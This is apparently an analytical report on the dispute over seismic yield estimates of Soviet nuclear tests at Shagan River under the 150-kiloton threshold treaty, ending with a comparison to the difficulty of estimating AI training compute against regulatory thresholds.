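| | 2 November 1972 | 10 December 1972 | Implied ratio of yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-wave magnitude | 6.16 | 5.96 | 1.8 |
| Lg magnitude | 6.118 | 6.095 | 1.06 |
| Announced yield (kilotons) | 165 | 140 | 1.18 |

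The Lg waves come much closer to the announced ratio, so the variation with position must be in the P waves. A false scale factor in the Soviet figures would not affect this argument, because it would cancel in the ratio. In *NORSAR P-wave detection and yield estimation of selected Semipalatinsk explosions* (1989), Ringdal reported the same result for four announced yields, including one from the nearby Degelen testing area. The scatter around a straight line was 0.028 units for Lg and 0.069 for P waves. He had to adjust the Lg reading for the December 1972 test, because the Soviets had fired a smaller explosion at Degelen seconds earlier and the two wave trains overlapped.

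Jih and Wagner (1991), in *Recent Methodological Developments in Magnitude Determination and Yield Estimation*, thought the paths of the P waves were part of the explanation. Waves from the north-eastern part of the site to North America and much of Europe have to cross the ground around one of the faults, or even travel along it, before reaching the deeper mantle.

Jih and Wagner also measured how well a single line relating magnitude to yield worked for all of Semipalatinsk. They fitted the line to 19 explosions, then repeated the fit 800 times, randomly varying every magnitude and yield within its error. Near 150 kilotons, individual yield estimates were uncertain by a factor of about 1.4 for both P waves and Lg waves. Sykes gave the same factor as the lowest uncertainty P waves could achieve at Shagan River without a separate curve for each part of the site.

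### A crater as a yardstick

Ringdal and Marshall wrote their study before the Soviet yields came out. To turn relative sizes into kilotons they used an explosion of 15 January 1965, which the Soviets had set off at shallow depth to make a reservoir. Soviet papers described its yield only as "above 100 kt", but they also gave the radius of the crater, 204 metres, and a rule relating radius to yield:

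radius in metres = 51 × Y^(1/3.4)

Solving for Y gives (204/51)^3.4, or 111 kilotons.

The crater explosion was a poor standard in one respect, because its magnitude came out too low. In a deeply buried test, some of the P wave travels upwards, reflects from the surface and follows the direct wave closely enough to enlarge the biggest swing. An explosion that breaks through the surface loses part of this effect. Ringdal and Marshall estimated the loss from recordings at Eskdalemuir in Scotland, using the ratio of the biggest swing to the first, which arrives before the reflection. The logarithm of this ratio averaged 0.75 for 46 contained explosions and was 0.62 for the crater explosion, so they added 0.13 to its magnitude of 5.87.

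NORSAR had not yet existed in 1965. Ringdal and Marshall therefore estimated what its Lg magnitude would have been in three ways: from the corrected P-wave magnitude, from the first pulse of the P wave, and from older Lg readings elsewhere. The answers were 6.02, 5.91 and 5.95. They took the average, 5.96, and assumed a slope of 0.9:

Lg magnitude = 4.12 + 0.9 log Y

Several steps in this chain of inference are uncertain, and Ringdal and Marshall noted that a 10 percent error in the assumed yield of the crater explosion would shift all their other yields by 10 percent. Their estimates for the tests of 1969, November 1972 and December 1972 were 135, 167 and 162 kilotons, and the Soviet article later published yields of 125, 165 and 140. When Ringdal refitted the line to four of the published yields, the constant rose only from 4.12 to 4.136, which lowers every estimate by about 4 percent.

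The agreement shows that two sets of Soviet statements, made some twenty years apart, were consistent with each other. This is reassuring because the earlier statements appeared in civil engineering papers, well before there was a threshold treaty to violate, but it is not an independent check, since both sets came from Soviet sources.

### A curve built without the Soviet weapon tests

Sykes wanted a curve for Shagan River that relied as little as possible on Soviet announcements. He used explosions of known yield from elsewhere, including American tests in Nevada, Alaska and Mississippi and French tests in Algeria. He included only those in hard rock or below the water table, where most of the energy gets into the ground. He then adjusted each magnitude to what it would have been in south-western Shagan River, using differences in attenuation that Der and colleagues had worked out in 1985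 from the frequencies in P waves. The adjustment for Nevada was 0.351 magnitude units.

Thirteen explosions gave the line

mb = 4.463 + 0.804 log Y

Two of the thirteen were Soviet peaceful explosions at Azgir, north of the Caspian Sea, whose yields Moscow had announced many years earlier. They mainly affected the slope and made little difference between 100 and 150 kilotons. Sykes then added four of the newly published Shagan River yields and fitted the line again:

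mb = 4.483 + 0.787 log Y

The curve 4.48 + 0.79 log Y is a rounded version of these figures. At 150 kilotons the two lines differ by less than 0.02 in magnitude, or about 5 percent in yield. After the adjustment for position, the three largest published yields, one from each part of the site, lay very close to the line Sykes had drawn without using them.

This was a fairly demanding test. If the Soviets had divided their yields by 1.5, those points would have been about 0.14 above the line, twice the 0.07 error Sykes allowed for it. Reducing each yield by 10 percent would have moved the points by only 0.04, too little to notice.

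The test depends on the adjustment of 0.351. With the US government's 1977 value of 0.2, the Soviet figures would look too low by a factor of about 1.5. Anyone defending 0.2 therefore had to suppose that the Soviets had understated all their old yields by this constant factor, which happened to make the bias look like 0.35. The JVE makes this hard to believe, because its yield also fitted the curve and Americans had measured it on site with their own equipment.

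### Averaging P and Lg waves

To use both kinds of wave, Sykes converted each Lg magnitude to the P-wave scale with the formula 1.090 × Lg magnitude − 0.440. He could then read both yields from the same curve and average their logarithms.

For the test of 2 November 1972, for example, the Lg magnitude of 6.118 becomes 6.229 on the P-wave scale, which corresponds to 165 kilotons. The P waves gave 144 kilotons, and the average is 154, compared with an announced yield of 165. For the December test, the P waves gave 125 kilotons and the Lg waves 153, with an average of 138 and an announced yield of 140. Without the adjustment for the north-eastern part of the site, the P-wave estimate for December would have been 82 kilotons.

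For 66 explosions above 10 kilotons, yields estimated from the two kinds of wave agreed well enough to give an average precision of a factor of 1.14 at 95 percent confidence. An error in the curve would shift all the yields together, and Sykes thought it was unlikely to exceed a factor of 1.2. Treating the two errors as independent gives a total uncertainty of a factor of about 1.25, slightly better than the 1.3 that the US government had claimed for CORRTEX. Sykes left surface waves out of the averages because the yields estimated from them scattered too much.

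By his account, Ringdal and Marshall's yields agreed with his to within about 15 percent. Both studies used NORSAR's Lg readings, so they could be expected to agree on which tests were larger. Their agreement on absolute yields is stronger evidence, because one study set its scale from a Soviet crater and the other mostly from American and French explosions.

### Where the other 25 kilotons went

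Earlier studies had disagreed about the yields of the largest Soviet tests. The surface-wave work of 1984 put them close to 150 kilotons, while Evernden and Marsh got a mean of about 175 kilotons for the five largest at Semipalatinsk, even after subtracting 0.45 magnitude units for bias.

The disagreement was small, as Sykes's curve shows. It gives a 150-kiloton explosion a magnitude of 6.20 in south-western Shagan River, and Evernden and Marsh's curve gives 5.70 in Nevada, so an analyst has to subtract 0.50 to convert a Shagan River magnitude to its Nevada equivalent. Evernden and Marsh had subtracted 0.05 less. Their mean of 175 kilotons corresponds to an uncorrected magnitude of 6.20, which is 154 kilotons on Sykes's curve. They had suspected an error of about this size.

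Attenuation in the mantle accounts for 0.35 of the 0.50, if the adjustment Sykes used is right. The remaining 0.15 is probably mostly due to the softer rock around most American tests. Evernden and Marsh had attributed their whole 0.45 to the mantle. The comparison does not settle how the total should be divided, but only the total matters for judging compliance.

The results are not fully reconciled. Ringdal and Marshall's line for P waves in the south-west puts a 150-kiloton explosion at magnitude 6.13, and on that line 6.20 would still mean 180 kilotons. The difference of 0.07 units equals the uncertainty Sykes gave for his own curve, and part of it may come from the stations each group used to calculate its magnitudes.

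### The largest tests after March 1976

Sykes's central estimates exceeded 150 kilotons for five Shagan River tests between the start of the limit and mid-1988: 157, 158, 162, 169 and 170. He noted that as methods had improved, both the number of tests estimated above the limit and the highest estimate had fallen. He had only P-wave data for two of the five.

Ringdal and Marshall list seven tests above the limit after March 1976, most by less than 10 percent. The table compares the two studies for the most important tests.

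| Test | Announced yield | Ringdal and Marshall | Sykes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 November 1972 | 165 | 167 | 154 |
| 10 December 1972 | 140 | 162 | 138 |
| 23 July 1973 | none | 202 | 193 |
| 18 August 1979 | none | 174 | 169 |
| 27 October 1984 | none | 163 | 170 |

The biggest disagreement concerns the test of 14 September 1980, which congressional sources had once put at around 700 kilotons. Ringdal and Marshall estimated 189 kilotons from P waves alone, because neither array had a usable Lg reading. Sykes estimated no test after March 1976 at more than 170 kilotons.

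The highest central estimate, 170 kilotons, could arise without a breach. If it came from the only test on record, the odds would favour a breach, but Ringdal and Marshall's list contains 19 tests under the treaty with estimates of 135 kilotons or more. Nineteen tests at exactly 150 kilotons, measured with a precision of a factor of 1.14, would on average produce a highest reading of about 170. The highest estimates on such a list are partly the result of upward errors, so the true yields of those tests are probably lower.

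Sykes concluded that all the tests were consistent with compliance, but wrote that he could not detect an excess of 10 percent or less with high confidence. He named the tests of August 1979 and October 1984 as the most likely to have exceeded the limit by that much. The cluster of yields he found near 138 kilotons is consistent with a state aiming at or slightly below the limit. If his curve underestimated yields by as much as its uncertainty allows, however, the cluster's true yield would be about 166 kilotons. If the Soviets aimed at 138, random error should have produced a highest reading of only about 156, so a few tests may have slightly exceeded 150.

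Sykes called the July 1973 explosion the largest underground test ever carried out at Shagan River. The chance that it exceeded 150 kilotons is about 97 percent, allowing for both random error and error in the curve. The test was legal because it took place a year before the two governments signed the treaty. Sykes thought these methods could identify any test above about 190 kilotons as over the limit.

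The new yields also contradict the Heritage Foundation's argument that the Soviets would never have spent the first years of the treaty testing at half the permitted yield. Ringdal and Marshall estimated that none of the eleven Shagan River tests they listed for April 1976 through the end of 1977 exceeded 88 kilotons. Later tests were about twice as large, as the foundation said, but it was mistaken in placing the early tests, rather than the later ones, near the limit.

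Sykes offered a reason why yields started low. The three big tests of 1972 and 1973 were the only Soviet explosions between 120 and 400 kilotons from 1970 until June 1979. Their yields suited the warheads of two missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-N-18, which the Soviet Union first deployed in 1977 and 1978. If he was right, the designers had finished testing in this range before the limit existed and did not need to test there again until they had new warheads.

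### The Russian catalogue of 1997

After the Soviet Union broke up, the Russian government published an official list of all 715 Soviet nuclear tests. *General Summary of the Soviet Underground Nuclear Test (UNT) program*, by Khalturin, Rautian and Richards, summarises the list. The list gives exact yields for only 27 of the 340 underground tests at Semipalatinsk, the latest from December 1974. It repeats the 1989 figures for the big tests of 1969 and 1972. For the disputed tests it gives only broad yield bands, one of which runs from 20 to 150 kilotons. Placing a test in that band repeats the Soviet claim of compliance without adding evidence for it.

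The catalogue gives the yield of the 1965 crater explosion as 140 kilotons, not the 111 that Ringdal and Marshall used. Using 140 would raise all their yields by 26 percent, putting the November 1972 test at about 210 kilotons against an announced 165, and the JVE explosion at about 145 against on-site readings of 115 and 122. More likely, the crater explosion produced weaker waves than they assumed. A correction of about 0.22 for its shallow depth, instead of 0.13, would remove the conflict. If so, the low yield and the small depth correction roughly cancelled in their calibration, and its success in predicting the 1989 yields was partly luck. Sykes's curve is unaffected because it does not use the crater explosion.

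The catalogue's annual totals are more useful, because they cover the years in dispute. They give the combined yield of all underground tests at Semipalatinsk, including those at Degelen and a third area, Murzhik. The right-hand column below gives the sum of Ringdal and Marshall's estimates for Shagan River alone, excluding one small 1984 event that was a chemical explosion.

| Year | Official total, all of Semipalatinsk (kilotons) | Seismic total, Shagan River only (kilotons) |
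|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 960 | 992 |
| 1980 | 600 | 641 |
| 1981 | 610 | 642 |
| 1982 | 470 | 475 |
| 1983 | 440 | 381 |
| 1984 | 1,130 | 1,089 |
| All six years | 4,210 | 4,220 |

The seismic total for one part of the site equals the official total for the whole site, which leaves no yield for about 50 other tests in those years. Most of those tests were small. If they averaged 10 kilotons, which is only a guess, Ringdal and Marshall's yields would be about 14 percent too high by the official figures. Their estimate for September 1980 would then fall from 189 kilotons to about 166, and their estimate for August 1979 from 174 to about 153.

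Like the yields published in 1989, these totals are a government's statements about its own tests, and they could all be overstated or understated by the same factor. The 1989 yields would have to be misstated by that factor too, and the JVE and Sykes's foreign explosions make a large one unlikely. On the evidence published so far, the largest Soviet tests under the treaty were probably between about 150 and 170 kilotons, with an uncertainty of roughly 25 percent on any single test.

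## Ratification in 1990 and the explanations for the long dispute

In February 1990, President George H. W. Bush's administration sent Congress its first report on Soviet compliance, which no longer called a Soviet breach of the 150-kiloton limit "likely". As van der Vink and Paine quote it, the report stated only that "past evidence suggested" that a number of Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. In his *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting the Report on Soviet Noncompliance*, Bush (1990) wrote that American compliance policy had on the whole made progress since the previous year, and credited the Soviets with constructive steps such as destroying illegally deployed radars.

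The new phrase describes the evidence without judging whether the tests broke the limit. Someone who still believed the charge could read it as the old finding in the past tense, and someone who had seen the latest, lower yield estimates could read it as a hint that the evidence had been misleading. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported in September 1990 that government experts had learned more about the geology of the Soviet sites, developed new methods of analysis and calibrated their seismic work with on-site measurements. These improvements had lowered the estimated yields of both past and current Soviet tests.

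### A charge that lapsed

No American administration appears to have formally withdrawn the accusation. Hafemeister, who worked on arms control treaties for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee from 1990 to 1992, writes that Bush "reversed" Reagan's decision in 1990, though that seems too strong a description of the wording "past evidence suggested". In 1992 the Senate required the president to report on Soviet violations of arms control agreements and their military significance, but it left the test ban treaties off its list of agreements. The resulting report of March 1993 therefore did not have to cover the status of the accusation.

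The US government came closest to withdrawing the accusation thirty years later, in a State Department official's review of its compliance reports since 1984. Ford (2020), in *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, wrote that joint verification work with the Soviets had "put this concern to rest, demonstrating that the Soviets had not been cheating". Most of the paper is about Russian violations of other agreements, so Ford was not trying to flatter Moscow. But this is a passing remark in a historical survey, and it goes further than the evidence. The Joint Verification Experiment showed that the old American method overestimated Soviet yields, but it could not rule out that an earlier test had reached 160 kilotons.

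As the charge about yields faded, the United States accused the Soviet Union of a different violation. By Ford's account, the 1990 report found that the Soviet Union had breached the 1963 treaty by letting radioactive material from underground tests escape into the atmosphere. Two tests in February 1989 had leaked, and a radioactive cloud had drifted over a town about 70 kilometres from the Semipalatinsk site. Soviet officials called the leaks harmless but did not deny them, so neither side had to estimate yields from seismic magnitudes to establish what had happened.

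### The protocol and the Senate vote

Bush and Gorbachev signed new verification protocols to the threshold treaty and the treaty on peaceful explosions in Washington on 1 June 1990. The Senate committee's summary gives the yields at which each measure became available:

| Explosion | What the other side could do |
|---|---|
| Weapon test above 35 kilotons | Inspect the site |
| Weapon test above 50 kilotons | Measure the shock wave on site with a hydrodynamic method such as CORRTEX, and record the test at seismic stations inside the testing country |
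| Peaceful explosion, or group of them, above 50 kilotons in total | Measure the shock wave of each explosion |
| Group of peaceful explosions above 150 kilotons in total | Also set up a local seismic network, and withhold agreement until satisfied with the verification procedures |

The 50-kiloton level matches the yield above which the Reagan administration had claimed that CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3. The lower, 35-kiloton level for inspections was mainly a defence against concealment. A state can muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity or in porous rock, so that less of its energy becomes seismic waves. Without inspections, a 300-kiloton test would have to look half its real size to pass as legal. With inspectors examining every test announced above 35 kilotons, the Soviets would have had to make it look almost nine times smaller and keep its preparation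 secret. No witness from the executive branch expected them to try. The committee estimated that digging a suitable cavity would take years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the Soviets might still be caught.

The committee thought that seismic stations inside the Soviet Union might add little to American confidence. The NRDC, which had set up the first American stations there, disagreed. In *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols*, Cochran (1990) told the committee on the NRDC's behalf that running the whole seismic network for a year cost a fraction of what one hydrodynamic measurement did. The network also recorded every test, including those too small for on-site measurement. The protocol named three stations for American use, at Arti, Obninsk and Novosibirsk. Cochran pointed out that nobody yet knew whether they would pick up Lg waves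 from Novaya Zemlya clearly enough to meet the protocol's standard. This mattered because public opposition in Kazakhstan was pushing Soviet testing towards the Arctic.

On 25 September 1990 the Senate consented unanimously to both treaties. The party leaders had agreed that nobody would offer amendments, and the resolution endorsed both continued weapon testing and negotiations towards a complete ban. The administration had declared that the treaties must be implemented for an unspecified period before any further limits.

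The Soviet Union carried out its last test on 24 October, at Novaya Zemlya, and the treaties entered into force in December. The United States therefore never got to use the treaty right to measure large Soviet tests on site, which it had spent most of a decade negotiating.

### Why the overestimate lasted

The American analysts adopted too small a bias correction in 1977, and the government did not abandon the resulting charge of Soviet violations until 1990. Van der Vink and Paine attribute the delay mainly to opposition to a complete test ban. Officials who wanted to keep testing feared that a ratified threshold treaty would lead to demands for a lower threshold and then for a complete ban. They could easily answer those demands as long as the existing treaty seemed unverifiable and the Soviets seemed to be breaking it. CORRTEX also suited these officials, because it cannot measure a secret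 test and so is useless for policing a complete ban.

The best evidence for this motive comes from Frank Gaffney, a Pentagon official responsible for nuclear arms control policy until shortly before he wrote about it in 1988. Cochran quotes Gaffney as saying that the more time was spent on monitoring methods irrelevant to a complete ban, the easier it would be to fend one off. But the fuller quotation in van der Vink and Paine shows that Gaffney introduced the argument with "The thinking goes like this" and attributed it to people in the government who regarded the limitations of CORRTEX as virtues. The passage is therefore good evidence that some officials thought this way, but it is not a statement of policy. White House officials anonymously gave *Scientific American* a similar account that October. Hafemeister also believes that the 1987 finding was meant to relieve the pressure to join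 Gorbachev's call for a ban.

The motive of preventing a test ban fits the later years better than the earlier ones. Jimmy Carter was president when the Air Force's review panel chose the low correction. He wanted a complete test ban and withdrew both treaties from the Senate to concentrate on it, so his administration was unlikely to have sponsored a plot against one. The agencies' positions in 1987 also did not match their interest in testing. The Department of Energy, which built the warheads and ran the Nevada site, doubted the charge of Soviet violations, while the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, whose purpose was to promote agreements, supported it.

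The panel's caution about underestimating Soviet tests explains the beginning of the dispute much better. Defenders of the official position in the 1980s saw the same caution as a virtue. The Heritage Foundation wanted "ironclad" verification requirements before the United States entered any arms control agreement. The Senate committee did not oppose ratification, but it still concluded that the government's inability to tell whether the Soviets had broken the limit was sufficient reason to negotiate stricter protocols.

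The committee's conclusion is a sound defence of the protocols and probably the best available defence of the Reagan administration's general approach, but it does not justify the word "likely". It also omits that the uncertainty arose partly because American analysts had deliberately set a correction low.

Secrecy made that choice hard to challenge, because an outside seismologist could show that a large bias existed but could not identify the error in an official estimate. Hafemeister thinks that in a more open scientific environment, Jack Evernden and Lynn Sykes, who had argued for a higher value, would not have had to wait for CORRTEX to vindicate them. The title of *Lies that stopped a test ban*, an article from the US Geological Survey in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, shows some of the frustration. The article dismissed the last supposed seismological argument against banning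 all but small tests as no truer than most of the others.

However, secrecy does not explain why people with clearances disagreed, since the three agencies that doubted the charge in 1987 could see the same classified numbers as the three that supported it. Secrecy did allow the government to leave the disagreement unresolved for years without publishing a calculation that others could check.

There was also some ordinary slowness in adopting new methods. The government kept using P waves alone after researchers had shown the value of adding other waves, so policy makers were still told that the uncertainty was "a factor of two". Cochran dates the studies that established the value of Lg waves for estimating yields to 1985 and later, so an analyst in 1980 could hardly have used them. But the analyst could have found the main mistake without them, because the evidence for a larger bias correction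 was already available in 1977.

These explanations conflict less than their supporters suggest, because they account for different years. Caution explains the number set in 1977, and secrecy explains how it was shielded from outside criticism. Neither fully explains why the administration kept repeating the finding after the CIA lowered its estimates in January 1986, when it had better information. Opposition to a test ban seems the most likely reason for that, but the evidence is circumstantial. Gaffney and the unnamed officials explained only the preference for CORRTEX, and nobody has produced a document showing that officials kept repeating the charge to delay a ban.

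The Soviet side had its own reasons for accepting the long detour through on-site measurement. A Soviet foreign ministry official told Paine in 1990 that after Gorbachev's moratorium failed, Moscow's aim in the test talks was "not to offend" Reagan and Bush, because it wanted agreements on strategic weapons and on forces in Europe. Van der Vink and Paine also suspect that Soviet weapon designers, who received the American proposal warmly, saw it as a way to ease domestic pressure to end testing.

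### What each kind of error cost

The most obvious effect of the overestimate was to delay ratification, but it did not cause the whole delay. More than fourteen years passed between the start of the limit and the treaty's entry into force. The treaty went unratified for the first few years because Carter wanted a complete test ban instead. Supporters of a complete ban feared that a third of the Senate plus one, enough to block any treaty, would use the ratification debate to attach conditions that ruled out a ban. One can reasonably blame the accusation of Soviet violations only for the delay from 1982 on, after the charge became public.

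Delay also postponed the data that would have exposed the error. If the Senate had ratified the treaty in 1982, the protocol's two calibration yields for each testing area would have been due six years before the Soviets handed over any. If the Soviets had reported those yields honestly and to within 10 percent, and the explosions had varied as much as those in Nevada, two tests would have determined the site correction to within a factor of about 1.24. By Sykes's figures, the American estimates were too high by a factor of 1.55, so two yields would probably have been enough to show the error. If Carter had ratified the treaty in 1977, the same data could have arrived in the year the panel was choosing its number. The United States might have refused to believe the Soviet figures, but it would still have had specific figures to check.

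Van der Vink and Paine argue that the dispute's greater harm was lost progress towards a complete ban. The United States set off about 220 underground explosions between 1976 and ratification, and the Soviet Union about 278. An accurate yield estimate probably would not have prevented many of them. Reagan and Bush opposed further limits on testing for reasons unrelated to Shagan River, and would have needed persuading even if every Soviet test had measured under the limit. In September 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, Congress imposed a testing moratorium despite Bush's objections to a ban.

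The Senate committee tried to find out how much harm the Soviets could have done by testing over the limit without being caught. It asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff what level of evasion would be militarily significant, and the secretary of energy what the Soviets would need to carry it out. The answers went into a classified intelligence estimate in July 1990. In its public findings, the committee wrote that American experts could not think of a reason for the Soviets to commit the minor violations that the remaining uncertainty would permit.

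A rough calculation shows why. By the Defense Department's account, most Soviet intercontinental missile warheads in 1987 had yields of around 500 kilotons, so even an illegal test would usually have been a partial one:

| Yield of the test (kilotons) | Share of a 500-kiloton warhead's yield | Accuracy gain equivalent to the extra yield |
|---|---|---|
| 150 (legal) | 30% | none |
| 165 | 33% | 3% |
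| 190 | 38% | 8% |
| 300 | 60% | 21% |

The last column applies to a warhead deployed at the tested yield and aimed at a hardened target such as a missile silo. A common measure of its effectiveness rises as the two-thirds power of yield and falls as the square of the average miss distance, so cutting the miss distance by 3 percent helps about as much as raising the yield by 10 percent. Cochran also noted that designers did not need to test a warhead at full yield to certify it. They would have learned very little from a 165-kiloton test that they could not have learned from a legal one.

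The Defense Department's concern was reasonable for tests at 300 kilotons, but a Soviet programme of such tests would have stood out even in fairly crude seismic data with the right bias correction. During the hearings on the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, Paul Nitze, a veteran American arms negotiator, told the Senate that verification was effective if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to deny the other side its benefit. Secretary of State James Baker repeated this standard in 1992 and added that verification should also reveal patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk. Calibrated seismology could meet Nitze's standard for the threshold treaty, but Baker's addition was harder to meet because no available method could reliably distinguish a pattern of tests at 160 kilotons from one at 150.

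One benefit of the accusation was that it led to American scientists working at a Soviet test site and to data that eventually cleared the Soviets of large violations. Van der Vink and Paine, who are critical of the policy, regard the acceptance of intrusive inspection as a useful precedent. But a request for measurements without the accusation might well have achieved the same, given the Soviet offer of 1987.

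### Two later accusations

On 16 August 1997 seismometers detected a small disturbance in the Russian Arctic. The National Interest's *Is Russia Testing Nuclear Weapons Again?* quotes Ralph Alewine, then director of the Pentagon's nuclear treaty programmes, as saying that an event "with explosive characteristics" had occurred near the test range at Novaya Zemlya. The suspicion of a nuclear test was serious because Russia and the United States had both signed the 1996 treaty banning all such tests.

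This time the difficulty was establishing the event's location and nature rather than its size. Seismologists outside the government, using openly available recordings, placed it beneath the Kara Sea, roughly 130 kilometres from the test site. In November the CIA accepted that it was not nuclear, although its experts could not say whether it had been an earthquake or some other explosion. The correction had taken less than three months. Outsiders in the 1980s had also found the government's mistake but could not prove it without knowing the yield of a Soviet test, whereas anyone with enough recordings could work out where the Kara Sea event had happened. The National Interest article, written more than twenty years later, still lists Alewine's statement among the evidence that Russia had been testing.

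The second case is still open. In February 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test in June 2020, which China denied. American officials cited a small seismic event recorded in Kazakhstan. The organisation that runs the international monitoring network for the 1996 treaty replied that the signals were too weak to establish their cause with confidence. Rombach and Wirth treat the charge as unconfirmed in *Sprengstoff für die internationale Sicherheit*, an analysis for the German Institute for International and Security Affairs.

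The suspicion that China muffled nuclear explosions in underground cavities is harder for seismologists to check than the yields at Shagan River. The Senate committee worried about the same method in 1990, but the suspected Chinese explosions had yields far below 150 kilotons. A weak signal could come from a muffled nuclear test, a mine blast or a small earthquake, and the absence of a strong signal does not show whether a test took place. If a muffled test leaves almost no trace, an accuser can also explain away almost any lack of evidence.

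Unlike in the 1980s, an organisation that belongs to neither party now monitors testing, and it could comment on the charge within days from its own data. American reports have also become more explicit about what the government does not know. Ford quotes the 2020 report as finding that Russia had conducted experiments with some nuclear yield, contrary to the American "zero-yield" standard, while stating that the United States did not know "how many, if any" took place in 2019. The 1984 report on Soviet testing was less specific about its gaps.

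In other respects the dispute with China resembles the earlier one with the Soviet Union. The United States and China have signed the 1996 treaty but not ratified it, so its provisions for on-site inspection are not available. Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that the administration had been raising the matter with Beijing in quiet talks, much as Carter had first protested to Moscow in private. The American government is also still working to improve its detection of low-yield nuclear tests, and set off an underground chemical explosion for this purpose on 30 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, explains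 that the experiment imitated a test muffled in this way, the kind that China is alleged to be conducting. Officials may have planned it long before they made the accusation. Its results could help with future signals, but outside seismologists have only a very faint recording from June 2020, which is not enough to confirm or refute the charge.

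## The same measurement problem in limits on AI training compute

Some AI laws and proposed treaties set thresholds in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Developers rarely publish this number for their best models, so outsiders have to estimate it. The estimates depend on assumptions that may be wrong for many models at once, much as the American bias correction was wrong for every test at Shagan River.

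The two best-known thresholds in force in December 2026 are in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. The AI Act imposes extra requirements on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which include those trained with more than 10^25 operations, as Kumar and Manning (2025) explain in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. SB 53 covers developers of "frontier models", which it defines as models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the National Law Review, these developers must publish a report on each new frontier model, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks, as Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others note in the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026).

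A developer may cross either threshold but then takes on duties, so the accusation would be that it had neglected those duties. Caps on training compute exist only in proposals for international agreements. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of these proposals. The numerical limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, and four proposals leave the number open.

The negotiators of 1974 had to choose between limiting seismic magnitude, which distant stations could measure, and limiting yield, which mattered to weapon designers. Training compute has neither advantage, because outsiders cannot measure it directly and it is only a rough guide to what a model can do. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) therefore recommended using it as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, and updating the thresholds as the technology changed.

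### Two ways to estimate a training run

The first method starts from the model. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, and its training text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The usual rule, given for example in *scaling laws as governance clocks*, is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3.2 × 10^23 operations. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count.

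The second method starts from the hardware:

operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training achieves. It is always below 100 percent, partly because chips have to wait for data and for one another.

Suppose an analyst learns that a developer trained a model on 50,000 chips for 90 days, and that each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second. At full speed the chips would perform 3.9 × 10^26 operations. The actual total depends on what else the analyst assumes:

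| Assumption | Operations |
|---|---|
| 40 percent utilisation | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| 25 percent utilisation | 9.7 × 10^25 |
| 40 percent utilisation, with only half the chips working on this model | 7.8 × 10^25 |
| 40 percent utilisation, with shorter numbers that double the peak speed | 3.1 × 10^26 |

The run crosses California's threshold if utilisation is above 25.7 percent. It crosses the EU's if utilisation is above 2.6 percent, which would not be in dispute. As with the Soviet tests, the assumption affects whether the limit appears to have been exceeded only when the true value is fairly close to it.

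If developers generally achieve 25 percent hardware utilization and the analyst assumes 40 percent, every estimate is 1.6 times too high. The 1977 bias correction happened to inflate Soviet yields on Sykes's curve by a similar factor, 1.55. Estimating compute for more models would not reduce the analyst's error, because every estimate shares it.

### Evidence on actual errors

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took considerably fewer (Kaplan, 2026). This gave outsiders a rare chance to check their estimates of Anthropic's training compute. Kaplan added that public estimates had typically been too high.

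Random errors would have made about half the estimates too low, so this suggests a systematic error, at least for this company. The information comes from the party being measured, as the Soviet yields published in 1989 did. Anthropic could also benefit from a low figure, because a model below 10^26 falls outside California's definition. But nobody appears to have produced evidence against the information.

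At least one outside analyst used the disclosure to correct an estimate. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, had earlier guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models initially took about 3 × 10^26 operations. The revised guess was about a quarter of that:

| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per parameter | 120 | 60 |
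| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Computing power, in Nvidia H100 chips | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Operations by the six-times rule | 3.0 × 10^26 | 7.3 × 10^25 |

A regulator who relied on the earlier figure would have put the model at three times California's threshold, while the revised figure puts it below it. Both figures are one person's guesses, but the size of the revision is informative because Nesov had worked out the problem in some detail.

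Nesov could not tell from Kaplan's statement which assumption was wrong, because it gave an upper limit for most of the models without naming them or giving a figure for any one. An analyst could have kept the 650 billion parameters and met the same limit by reducing the training text to 39 tokens per parameter.

The two methods of estimation are also less independent than they look. Nesov had inferred the model's size partly from Anthropic's profit from serving it to customers, which required him to assume how efficiently the chips run. Assuming a lower efficiency reduced the inferred number of parameters, and therefore the result of the six-times rule. Similarly, Sykes and his colleagues chose a bias that made the P waves agree with the surface waves, so that agreement was no longer a separate check.

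Compute estimates can also be too low. *Thomson* (2026), a developer's account of training its own models, estimates compute in the format of the EU rules. The chips could have performed at most 7.1 × 10^23 operations, and the developer put the actual number at 4.6 × 10^23, an average utilisation of about 65 percent. Assuming a flat 30 percent would have given less than half that number. The developer calls 30 percent "conservative", but a company checking that it is below a legal limit should assume a high utilisation to be cautious. In 1977, the Air Force's panel also wanted a "conservative" correction, and the resulting yields were too high.

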